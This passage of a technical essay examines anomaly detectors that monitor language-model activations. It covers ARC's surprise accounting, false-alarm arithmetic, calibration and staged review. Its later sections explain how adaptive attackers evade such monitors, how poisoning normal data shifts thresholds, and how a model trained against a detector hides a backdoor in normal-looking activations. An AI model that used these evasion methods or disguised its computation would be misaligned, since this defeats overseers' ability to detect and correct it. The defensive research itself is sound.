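The surprise of the explanation is the number of bits needed to state the patterns it relies on. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is when those patterns are known. Their sum resembles the MDL total, L(M) + L(D|M).

ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, yet it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Four explanations of this give the following totals:

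| Patterns in the explanation | Bits to state them | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE are equally likely for each output, so each TRUE carries one bit of surprise. If the final gate is an OR, it outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. The total surprise of 256 TRUE outputs then falls from 256 bits to 256 × log₂(4/3), or 106.25 bits, plus one bit to specify that the gate is an OR rather than an AND.

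The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern. At the first layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other lacks one, and at later layers the halves match. Stating this takes 15 bits, one for each pair of positions. The two signals entering the final gate therefore tend to be opposites, with a correlation of −0.125. This raises the probability of TRUE to about 0.78, but the total hardly changes.

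The last pattern is that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. Stating this for the seven pairs takes seven more bits. Together, the patterns make the bottom half compute the negation of the top half. A statement or its negation is always true, so no surprise remains. ARC doesn't expect a better explanation to exist, because the circuit's designer built in these patterns and chose everything else at random.

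Surprise accounting tries to explain why a particular circuit produces its outputs, whereas ordinary MDL only describes the outputs. Given only the 256 outputs, MDL would choose the model "always TRUE", which takes almost no bits but doesn't explain the circuit's behavior. Both methods share the weakness that their bit counts depend on which options are assumed beforehand and how likely each one is. Noting the OR gate takes one bit if AND and OR are the only options and equally likely, but two bits if there are four equally likely kinds of gate. For a neural network, there is no agreed list of options.

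### From explanations to a detector

Christiano's post also outlines how a detector could use an explanation to flag new inputs. Suppose three separate reasons account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases in which the model predicts a diamond on camera, and the operator is confident that bad reasons account for at most 1%. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99% of the cases could then be the full set of good ones. The 90% and 9.5% reasons together cover 99.5%, so the detector flags a new input that only the 0.5% reason explains. It doesn't flag an input explained by the 9.5% reason, because the other two reasons cover only 90.5% of the cases.

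In this simple case, the detector assigns a code length to each reason and flags the reasons with long codes. The 0.5% reason takes 7.6 bits and the 9.5% reason takes 3.4 bits. A harmless but rare reason would raise a false alarm. Real explanations won't divide neatly into separate reasons, and ARC hasn't yet worked out how to handle that.

### How far this has got on real networks

ARC has applied heuristic explanations to a small transformer trained on a simple algorithmic task, and estimated the transformer's accuracy much more closely than formal proofs could. For larger networks, ARC planned in 2024 to give an explanation adjustable parameters and train it alongside the model, using gradient descent to minimise the total surprise. Practical work has remained small in scale. According to *Low probability estimation* (2025), ARC tested methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs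 on transformers with one to four layers, then turned to theory on simpler networks with random weights.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes the center's current aim of detecting structure as training adds it to a model and using that structure to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano writes that nobody can yet use the workings of GPT-5.6 to predict how often it will solve simple randomly generated maths problems. He thinks good explanations very likely exist, but puts the chance that finding them is tractable below 50%.

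Another line of research has made more progress by pursuing a less ambitious goal. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that minimise the description length of its behaviour on each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) builds on that approach by splitting each weight matrix into many simple pieces, trained so that the network needs only a few for any one input. Removing the others, even in the most damaging combination, should barely change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues used the pieces to trace how a language model closes brackets and chooses gendered pronouns, and to edit the model's weights by hand.

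The same pieces could provide an anomaly score. The simple code for SAE entries would work here too, using more bits for pieces that the model needs less often on trusted inputs. An input that relies on a rarely needed piece would then get a high score even if its activations looked normal. The code would again miss strange combinations of common pieces. The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama 3.1 8B.

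## False alarms and what they cost

Most results so far come from test sets in which anomalies are common. Chen and colleagues, for example, tested their detectors on more unsafe examples than safe ones. In deployment, perhaps one request in ten thousand is unsafe. At that rate, even a detector that flags only a small share of normal requests can raise hundreds of false alarms for every real case.

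### How prevalence determines precision

Precision is the share of flagged items that are true anomalies. Let π be the prevalence (the share of all items that are anomalies), t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. Among N items, the detector flags Nπt anomalies and N(1 − π)f normal items, so

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

On Llama 3 8B, the detector that measures distance to the nearest cluster centre caught 45.7% of unsafe examples at a false-positive rate of 5%. If it screened a million requests, of which 100 were unsafe, it would catch about 46 of them and also flag about 50,000 safe requests. Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct, a precision of 0.09%. Catching all 100 at the same false-positive rate would raise the precision only to 0.2%.

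Even 46 may be too high. The 45.7% is an average over three categories of unsafe examples. When Chen and colleagues pooled the categories in another test, the same detector caught only 13.7% of the unsafe examples, with the threshold again set to flag 5% of familiar safe examples.

The ratio of real cases to false alarms is

(t/f) × π/(1 − π),

so the quality of the detector enters only through t/f. Here t/f is about 9, and a flag provides log₂ 9.1, or 3.2, bits of evidence that a request is unsafe. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe, it takes 13.3 bits to reach even odds. These bits are different from the bits in a code length. A flagged activation may take hundreds more bits to encode than the average one, but if many normal activations do too, the flag is still weak evidence.

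Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about computer security. His example is a small network that logs a million records a day, including two intrusions that affect ten records each. A detector that catches all 20 records needs a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of them at the same false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms are real. At a false-positive rate of one in 1,000, only 2% are real even if the detector catches all 20.

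Based on studies of operators in power stations and other plants, Axelsson thought most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half the time. False alarms take up people's time and, by reducing their trust, make them less likely to act on real alarms.

### Screening newborns by code length

Compression-based detectors can reach very low false-positive rates on suitable data. The best example is Smets and Vreeken's study of newborn screening for MCADD, a metabolic disorder that affects about one person in 10,000. Without a diagnosis it kills 20% to 25% of patients and leaves many survivors with severe brain damage.

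The data covered 32,916 healthy babies and eight with the disease. Each record held 21 features from blood tests, mainly concentrations of compounds called acylcarnitines and ratios between them. Smets and Vreeken split each feature into at most ten ranges, which gave 195 possible items. Their detector, OC3, encoded each record using a dictionary of common item combinations. In 10-fold cross-validation, all eight sick babies were among the 15 records with the longest codes. The sick babies' codes also made medical sense, because they grouped together the measurements that experts use for diagnosis.

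A threshold that flags exactly those 15 records has a precision of 53% (8/15) and a false-positive rate of about 0.02% (7/32,916). The ratio t/f is about 4,700, so a flag provides 12.2 bits of evidence, compared with 3.2 bits for the detector on Llama.

However, nobody could have known in advance to stop at 15. Flagging the top 30 would have cut the precision to 27%. Also, with only eight cases, a detector that misses 30% of sick babies would still catch all of them about 6% of the time. Finally, the disease was more than twice as common in this data as in the general population. At a rate of one case in 10,000, the same error rates would give a precision of 32%.

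The healthy babies with the longest codes had rare combinations of other acylcarnitine values. Smets and Vreeken point out that these babies really are outliers, although they don't have MCADD. A better compressor would probably still flag them. This hardly matters in newborn screening, where retesting seven healthy babies is a small burden compared with the benefit of finding eight sick ones. But a monitor for a language model has to handle far more kinds of harmless rarity.

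### Setting a threshold without anomalies

An operator usually has to choose the threshold from normal data alone. Smets and Vreeken use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any score X with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Pr(X ≥ μ + kσ) ≤ 1/(1 + k²).

To guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 1%, 1 + k² has to be 100, which puts the threshold about 10 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a Gaussian, 2.3 standard deviations would be enough. The higher threshold makes unusual activations harder to detect. Under the Gaussian code for activations of 4,096 numbers, 10 standard deviations of code length is about 650 bits. An activation that is unusual in only one direction would have to lie about 30 standard deviations from the mean in that direction to add that many bits, compared with about 15 for the lower threshold.

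A tighter option is the empirical quantile, which is the score that 1% of held-out normal examples exceed. Conformal calibration turns this into a guarantee. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, apply it to classifiers that screen email for phishing. Given n normal calibration examples, a new item x with score s(x) gets the p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least s(x)) / (n + 1),

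and the detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α. Suppose x is normal and exchangeable with the calibration examples, which means that every ordering of the n + 1 items is equally likely. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the chance of a flag is at most α, whatever the shape of the distribution. Since p(x) can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), a target of 0.01% requires at least 9,999 normal examples.

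This guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, so the threshold from any particular set may have a higher false-positive rate than the guaranteed one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* gives the number of examples needed for 95% confidence in a single threshold. If the threshold is the highest of m independent calibration scores, certifying a false-positive rate of 5% requires 0.95^m ≤ 0.05, or at least 59 examples. By the same formula, a rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000 examples and a rate of 0.01% about 30,000. One of the paper's four tests had only 23 calibration examples, too few to certify even a rate of 10%.

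Conformal calibration helped most where the scores were coarse. When Bista and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to score emails, the scores took only 11 different values. An ordinary threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate flagged 4.0% of legitimate emails, while the conformal threshold flagged 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With a classifier whose scores took 1,176 different values, the false-positive rate was 0.8% with the ordinary threshold and 0.6% with the conformal one. Code lengths also take many values, so the gain for a compression-based detector would probably be small.

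### When traffic changes

Empirical quantiles and conformal thresholds both assume that future traffic resembles the calibration data. Bista and colleagues state that if the two distributions differ by a total variation distance of ε (the largest difference in the probability they give to any event), the bound on the false-positive rate rises from α to α + ε. For instance, if a tenth of the traffic comes from a new application, a 1% rate could become 11%.

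Real increases in the false-positive rate can be even larger. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested text-similarity guardrails for AI agents. The threshold flagged none of 192 legitimate calibration replies for either of two models, which would have supported a false-positive rate below about 1.5% if those replies had been an independent sample of the later traffic. On new request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (36%).

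Activation monitors have the same problem. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* reports that, in a test on AI agents that read injected instructions, a monitor had a false-positive rate of 18.7%, although its threshold was meant to allow at most 10%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

An operator can at least watch for such changes. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a running test that raises an alarm when the p-values of recent traffic no longer follow their expected distribution. Its measured false-alarm rate was low, but the evaluation simulated normal traffic by drawing repeatedly from the same 500 reference scores, so the rate on fresh prompts could be higher. A shift alarm also does not show whether the new traffic is harmful.

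### Testing every token

A monitor that scores every token has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each token has a false-positive rate of p and the n tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal response is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If tokens were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token would flag 86% of normal responses with 2,000 tokens. To flag only 1% of them, the rate per token would have to be about one in 200,000. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, which usually lowers the share of responses flagged, but the rate per token alone doesn't determine by how much. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* notes that with a rate of p per token and n tokens, the rate per response can lie anywhere between p and np, up to a maximum of 100%.

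The simplest remedy is to calibrate on whole responses. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for models that control robots. It takes the highest score in each successful run and computes the conformal threshold from those maxima. The guarantee then covers the entire run, no matter how the scores within it depend on one another.

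This works only if new responses are about as long as the calibration responses, since longer ones have more chances to produce a high score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, ran into this problem with supervised probes for cyberattack requests. They trained the probes and set the thresholds on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens:

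| How the probe combines tokens | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.1% | 82% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3% |

The first two rows show the expected weaknesses of averaging and of taking the highest score, although the probes also differ in other ways. A short window does much better than either. A compression-based monitor could use the highest average code length over any ten consecutive tokens, though the best window length depends on how long the anomaly lasts.

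### When harmless inputs are new

A detector of unusual activations also flags harmless inputs that are merely new. To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues added the two harmless datasets mentioned in the first section to their safe test examples. One asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and the other contains ordinary requests to an assistant. The table gives the AUROC of the centre-distance detector:

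| Model | Familiar safe examples only | With two new harmless datasets | After calibration with 1% labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 | 0.522 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 | 0.712 | 0.978 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 | 0.386 | 0.985 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 | 0.750 | 0.969 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 | 0.454 | 0.962 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 | 0.265 | 0.986 |

On three of the six models the AUROC fell below 0.5, so the unsafe examples tended to look more normal than the harmless ones.

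The new datasets probably don't explain the whole drop. The first column averages over the three unsafe categories, while the other two columns pool them. On Qwen3, the share of unsafe examples caught at 5% false positives was also 42.9% in the first test but 0.0% in the second. Both thresholds depend only on familiar safe examples, so the new datasets can't have caused that difference.

The calibration in the last column uses the fact that unsafe and harmless new examples end up in different clusters. On every model, between two and nine clusters contain half of the unsafe examples, one to three others contain half of the new harmless ones, and these groups never overlap. Chen and colleagues label 1% of the examples of each kind and, for each cluster c, replace the score s with

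a_c × s + b_c.

They fit a_c and b_c by logistic regression and, where labels are scarce, pull these values towards a single fit for all clusters. The false-positive rate on the new datasets then fell to at most 4.1%. About ten labelled examples of each kind were enough to raise the AUROC to between 0.730 and 0.892.

The calibrated detector is hard to call unsupervised. A large b_c can flag nearly everything in a cluster because the labelled examples there were unsafe, and a negative a_c makes examples near the centre more suspicious than distant ones. In effect, the labels determine which regions the detector treats as dangerous, and the original score only refines the answer. The test examples come from the same unsafe categories and the same two harmless datasets as the labels, so the results don't show how the detector would handle a third new topic, or a new attack that lands in a cluster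 marked as harmless.

An alternative that needs no unsafe examples is to add the new harmless traffic to the normal data and refit the detector. Someone would have to check that traffic first, because any attacks in it would become part of the normal data. It would be useful to measure how much of the improvement this achieves.

### Choosing a response to a flag

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. The table returns to the million requests with 50,000 false alarms, assuming that the operator stores one activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each and that a human review takes two minutes:

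| Response | Cost of one false alarm | Cost of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Log the activation | 8 kilobytes | 0.4 gigabytes |
| Run a second automated check | One model run | 50,000 model runs |
| Ask a person to review it | Two minutes | About 1,700 hours |
| Refuse the request | One user without an answer | 50,000 refusals |

Logging flagged requests takes almost no resources but doesn't stop any harm. It lets an operator investigate later. It also lets the operator score many requests together, which gave the largest gain in EleutherAI's experiments. Human review would take about 36 hours for each unsafe request found. Refusing flagged requests would affect some users much more than others. A user whose normal work falls in one of the seven Llama clusters with false-positive rates above 50% could hardly use the service.

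Suppose that acting on a real case brings a benefit b and acting on a false alarm costs c. Acting on every flag pays off if

precision > c / (b + c).

At a precision of 0.09%, the benefit of a correct flag has to be about 1,100 times the harm of a false alarm for the monitor to be worth using. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) shows how much the required precision can vary. There, each flag inserts a tag that makes the model reconsider a step in its reasoning, which sometimes spoils correct reasoning. On Llama 3.1 8B this happens often enough that a monitor needs a precision of at least 56%, but in another case a monitor could be wrong more than 70% of the time and still improve accuracy.

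Operators can match the response to the strength of the evidence. Bista and colleagues clear an email automatically if its p-value is above 0.10, send it to an analyst if it is between 0.01 and 0.10, and escalate it to a specialist if it is below 0.01. At 0.005 or less, they block it reversibly. Exchangeability then guarantees that the system blocks at most 0.5% of legitimate emails. But up to 10% may still not be cleared automatically, which is nearly 5,000 a day for a company that receives 50,000 emails.

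### Staged review

An automated second check makes a high false-positive rate much easier to tolerate. Suppose the detector on Llama passes its 50,000 flags to a classifier that clears 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real cases. About 500 false alarms and 43 unsafe requests remain, so precision rises from 0.09% to 8% and human review takes 18 hours instead of 1,700. The classifier has to achieve that 99% on requests the detector flagged, which are probably harder to judge than ordinary ones. It also can't recover the 54 unsafe requests that the detector missed.

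If the second check after an anomaly detector is a classifier trained on known harms, it may clear the new kinds of trouble that the detector is meant to find. A language model prompted to look for anything wrong could avoid this, but it would probably make more mistakes on requests that are odd but harmless.

AI companies have used staged review with supervised monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that looks for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. The probe averages its output over recent tokens so that one spurious spike doesn't trigger it. Exchanges above a threshold go to a separate classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

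In a trial on production traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. An earlier system had refused 0.38%. The 0.05% includes any real attacks, so false positives made up at most 500 in a million requests. If 100 in a million were real attacks and the system caught them all, its precision would be 20%. Refusing 5.5% of requests would be unacceptable, so the probe is usable only with the larger classifier. Because the larger classifier runs on only a small part of the traffic, the whole system needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange.

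Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini have also informed a production system, but Kramár and colleagues report error rates only on test sets. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of harmless questions about cybersecurity. This difference is partly deliberate, because when setting the threshold they gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks and 25 times the weight of false alarms on cybersecurity questions. They also tried sending prompts to a language model only when the probe's score was neither clearly low nor clearly high. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the uncertainty was large.

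Both companies trained their probes on labelled examples of a specific kind of misuse. A brief search found no published false-positive rate for an unsupervised activation monitor on production traffic. The closest figures come from Chen and colleagues, who measured false-positive rates of 12% to 92% on unfamiliar harmless datasets. At 92%, the first stage would send nearly every unfamiliar request to the next stage and save almost no computation. Chen and colleagues also warn that operators who face too many false alarms may raise the threshold, which lets more unsafe requests through. They advise against replacing supervised monitors with such a detector.

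## Adversaries who know the detector

An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows how a detector works and takes it into account, for example by adjusting a request to a language model to evade the monitor. Such attackers have often lowered their anomaly scores without giving up their goal. Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that many published detectors for image classifiers failed once researchers tried stronger attacks.

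A detection rate measured on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide here, because the attacker needs only one success. If a detector catches 94% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 95% chance of getting past it at least once. The attacker would also trigger about 47 flags, so an operator who counts flags per user has a good chance of noticing.

### How far a threshold limits the attacker

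The attacker needs an input that leads to a harmful result and whose activation has a code of at most T bits, the detector's threshold. Kraft's inequality limits how many quantised activations can have codes that short. Each one adds at least 2^(−T) to a sum that can't exceed 1, so there are at most 2^T of them.

A threshold of 20 bits would leave at most about a million states unflagged, few enough to check one by one. But activations need far longer codes. For an SAE with 16,384 entries, naming the 100 active ones already takes about 875 bits, and 2^875 is roughly 10^263. The operator can't simply lower the threshold, because nearly all normal activations have to stay below it. More varied normal data require a higher threshold, so an attacker has more room against a monitor for a general assistant than against one for a narrow service. A two-sided test, which also flags unusually short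 codes, hardly changes this. Flagging codes under 800 bits removes at most 2^800 states, a negligible number next to the 2^900 that a 900-bit threshold could allow.

Counting the states that compress well enough to pass can make a threshold look much safer than it is. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible states, and a threshold of 10,000 bits excludes all but one in 2^55,536 of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are only about 2^1,661 prompts of 100 tokens. If prompts led to random states, almost certainly none would compress below the threshold. But a network maps most sensible text, including harmful requests, to activations that resemble normal ones. The count therefore limits how many states can pass but doesn't show whether any of them comes with a harmful result.

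### Differences that the score discards

Two activations that differ only in what the detector discards get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. On Gemma, Chen and colleagues use a centre distance that keeps 25 SAE entries. The SAE computes each entry from one weighted sum of the activation's 2,816 numbers, so the kept entries depend on at most 25 directions. The activation can move along at least 2,791 independent directions without changing its score, as long as it stays in the same cluster. On Llama, where the distance keeps 400 entries and activations have 4,096 numbers, there are at least 3,696 such directions.

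A harmful response might differ from a harmless one only along the directions the detector ignores. Nothing rules this out, since the language model uses the whole activation, but whether it can happen has to be tested. A code for the complete activation ignores no directions, but it still reduces thousands of numbers to one total length, so a shorter code for one part can offset a longer code for another.

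### Detecting manipulated images is nearly as hard as classifying them

Tramèr proves that, if computing time is ignored, noticing a manipulated image is easier than classifying it correctly by at most a factor of two in the size of the manipulation.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can also reject an input. This detector is robust on an image at distance ε if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either rejects it or classifies it correctly. Anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

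1. Run the detector on the altered image. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and return that label.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image found this way is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, by the triangle inequality. Within that distance, the detector correctly labels every image it accepts, so the returned label is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

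The second step requires a search far too large to run on real images. The result still matters because the construction needs no extra training data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. A claim about detection at distance ε is therefore also a claim about classification at ε/2, where researchers have much more experience of what is achievable. Conversely, a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε by rejecting any input that the classifier labels differently from some neighbour within ε/2, though this detector may reject more normal images.

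Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The results for one of the 12, Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, implied an accuracy of at least 81% at a distance where the best known classifier reached 59%. It would be surprising if such a simple statistic had succeeded where years of work on robust classifiers had not. Weak testing is a more likely explanation, since most of the 14 papers tried only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. A compression-based detector that seems to catch nearly every small manipulation of an image deserves the same suspicion.

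The theorem doesn't transfer directly to language models, because it requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality and an attack that stays close to an original with a known correct label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) why these conditions suit images better. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog doesn't fool a classifier, so it makes sense to limit how much the attacker may change. Harmful instructions are harmful however someone asks for them, so an attacker needn't stay near any particular prompt. Harm also has no formal definition that could supply the correct labels.

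One could apply the theorem to a restricted problem, such as one where the attacker may change at most ten tokens of a request. A detector robust to ten changes would imply a harm classifier robust to five. But real attackers don't have to stay within the limit, and robust text classifiers have no comparable track record to check the claim against. The theorem's poor fit to language models is little reassurance, because it shows that detection is already hard when the attacker can make only small changes.

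### Secrecy, several codes and randomness

An operator can make attacks harder to prepare by keeping the threshold, the choice of layers and the normal data secret. An attacker can still learn something about the threshold from each refusal, but learns less if the operator logs flags without visibly reacting. Rando and colleagues accept that secrecy and complicated defences have protected users, but warn that both also prevent outsiders from testing a system rigorously. It seems sensible to give testers full knowledge of the detector and treat secrecy as extra protection.

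Another option is to use several codes and flag anything that exceeds any of their thresholds. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that an attack gets past two detectors that see the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of getting past each one and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each misses 20% of attacks, two independent detectors both miss 4%, but with a correlation of 0.6 they both miss 13.6%. Two codes fitted to the same activations may well have a high correlation. In EleutherAI's experiments, detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on largely the same tasks.

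Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much layering safeguards helps. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is fairly easy to attack, and used attacks that took the safeguards into account. One of the seven, a separate guard model, blocked nearly everything, so they also tested the other six without it. Based on tests of each safeguard alone, attacks should have got past all six on 47% of the harmful tasks. They succeeded on 57%, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard, so layering gave less than half of the expected improvement.

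False alarms also increased. The model alone refused 8% of a set of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. The refusals of the seven safeguards, each tested alone, added up to 60%, but the assembled system refused 83%. Some safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they caused refusals that none of them caused alone. Passive detectors wouldn't interact this way, but their false alarms would still add up. Two codes that each flag 1% of normal items can flag up to 2% together.

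A monitor can also choose at random which code or layer to use for each request, so that an attacker can't prepare for a specific one. Running all the codes every time would catch at least as many attacks, so the benefit of choosing at random is less computation and fewer false alarms. An attacker who can try repeatedly may keep going until the monitor picks a code or layer that misses the attack. Randomness also makes the detector harder to test, because a weak attack may fail even against a poor detector. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), public leaderboards for earlier defences excluded randomised ones for this reason.

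### Contaminated normal data

Refitting the normal code on recent traffic reduces false alarms and gives attackers a moving target. It also gives anyone who sends traffic some influence over what counts as normal. Suppose a fraction c of the data comes from an attacker with distribution q, and the rest from the true normal distribution p. A code flexible enough to fit the mixture exactly uses

L(x) = −log₂[(1 − c)p(x) + c·q(x)] ≤ −log₂ q(x) + log₂(1/c).

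With 1% contamination, the attacker's items take at most 6.6 bits more than they would under a code designed for them. Normal items take at most 0.015 bits more than before, so the operator would see almost no change in how well they compress.

Contamination also affects a single Gaussian, even though it can't devote a separate component to the attack. An activation 30 standard deviations from the mean in one direction normally adds about 650 bits to the code length. If such activations make up 1% of the data used to fit the Gaussian, the estimated variance in that direction rises about tenfold, and the same deviation adds only about 64 bits. Even a much larger deviation would add no more than about 71 bits, because the squared distance divided by the estimated variance can't exceed (1 − c)/c, where c is the contaminated fraction. That limit is 99 here.

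Smets and Vreeken expected a few unnoticed anomalies in the training data to do little harm. That is reasonable for accidental anomalies, which tend to differ from one another, but an attacker can send many similar items. The MDL principle gives some protection to mixtures that add a cluster only when it saves more bits than its description takes. Describing a cluster centre of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes about 65,500 bits. If the cluster saves 600 bits per attack item, the attacker needs about 110 items before adding it shortens the total description.

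In tests of functional attribution by Keenan and colleagues, contaminating some trusted images with the attack's own trigger lowered the AUROC, but contaminating the same number with a different trigger barely changed it.

Screening new data with the old detector isn't enough, because attacks that already score low will pass. An operator can limit how much of the data comes from any one user and have people inspect a sample. Keeping the original code running also helps, because items that it flags and the new code accepts show what refitting has changed.

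### Training a model against its own monitor

An outside attacker has to find inputs for a fixed network, whereas training changes the network. If a developer penalises a model during training for activations with high anomaly scores, the score can fall because the model stops the unwanted computation, or because it does the same computation with activations that look normal. The score doesn't distinguish these cases. The counting bound doesn't help either, because training can move the unwanted computation to states with short codes.

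Keenan and colleagues produced such a disguise on purpose. They trained Gemma 2 2B to give a fixed reply to a trigger while keeping its activations inconspicuous to a Mahalanobis detector. The trained model still responded to the trigger every time. The table compares the AUROCs of several detectors on this model and on one that had learned a similar backdoor without the disguise:

| Detector | No disguise | Disguised from the Mahalanobis detector |
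|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis distance, activations scaled to length 1 | 0.953 | 0.853 |
| TED (nearest neighbours at each layer) | 0.972 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two models also differed in the amount and mix of their training data, so the disguise may not explain all of the change. Still, every detector based on activations did worse, although training used only the Mahalanobis detector. The autoencoder did worst, with an AUROC below 0.5, but it is erratic and scored only 0.454 on another, undisguised backdoor.

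Functional attribution was unaffected, which supports the case for testing mechanisms as well as activations. The result shows that a model trained to evade one kind of detector can still be caught by another. But the researchers never trained a model against functional attribution, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect a model trained to evade it.

Even without adding a penalty, a developer who discards every training run that sets off the monitor, or changes the training data until the alarms stop, still selects for models with low scores. An independent check therefore requires keeping at least one detector out of both training and these decisions, preferably one that isn't based on activations.

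### What a convincing test would report

Most of the evidence on activation detectors comes from attacks that weren't designed to evade them. For example, Chen and colleagues used jailbreaks that targeted each language model but not the detector, so their detection rates apply to attackers who don't know the detector is there.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that standard detectors could fairly easily find images crafted to fool a classifier, but that the team didn't test whether the detectors were themselves robust. The full update adds that detectors based on activations found such images in ordinary classifiers but not in classifiers hardened against them. Perhaps an image has to produce more normal activations to fool a hardened classifier, in which case hardening the classifier would weaken the detector's signal.

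Alotaibi and Ahmed come closer to an adaptive test of code length, though they test it on text. One of their safeguards flags prompts that the model's own token probabilities make unlikely, which are the prompts with long codes. It blocked none of 800 attack prompts, all written in fluent language. A probe on middle-layer activations blocked 30 of them, so its AUROC of 0.93 at separating ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones did not predict how it would do against an informed attacker.

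An adequate test of an activation monitor would report at least the following:

- **The attacker's knowledge and budget.** The attacker should know the normal code and the threshold. The report should state how many attempts and how much computation the attacker had, and include more than one kind of attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3% under one kind and 19% under another that had a thirtieth of the search budget.
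- **Results without the detector.** If an attack rarely works on the unprotected model, its failure against the monitor means little. This control also matters when comparing detectors. Without any safeguard, two runs of the same attack succeeded on many of the same tasks (a correlation of 0.62), and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. Much of the shared failure came from some tasks being easier than others.
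- **Evidence that the attack is strong.** Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a test that identifies weak attacks by slightly modifying the system under attack. If the modified system has a known weakness, an attack that can't find it is too weak to support any conclusion.
- **Harm and evasion together.** An attempt should count as a success only if it stays below the threshold and still produces the harmful result. Rando and colleagues warn that if the judge of harm works like the defence, both can miss the same cases and the defence will look nearly perfect.
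- **Both error rates at one threshold.** Tramèr could derive no useful bound on robustness from an AUROC alone. For an image classifier with a detector, the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate add up to an upper bound on failures. False positives should include unfamiliar harmless traffic.
- **Several repetitions.** On a second language model, two runs gave Alotaibi and Ahmed a clear result that the third run overturned.

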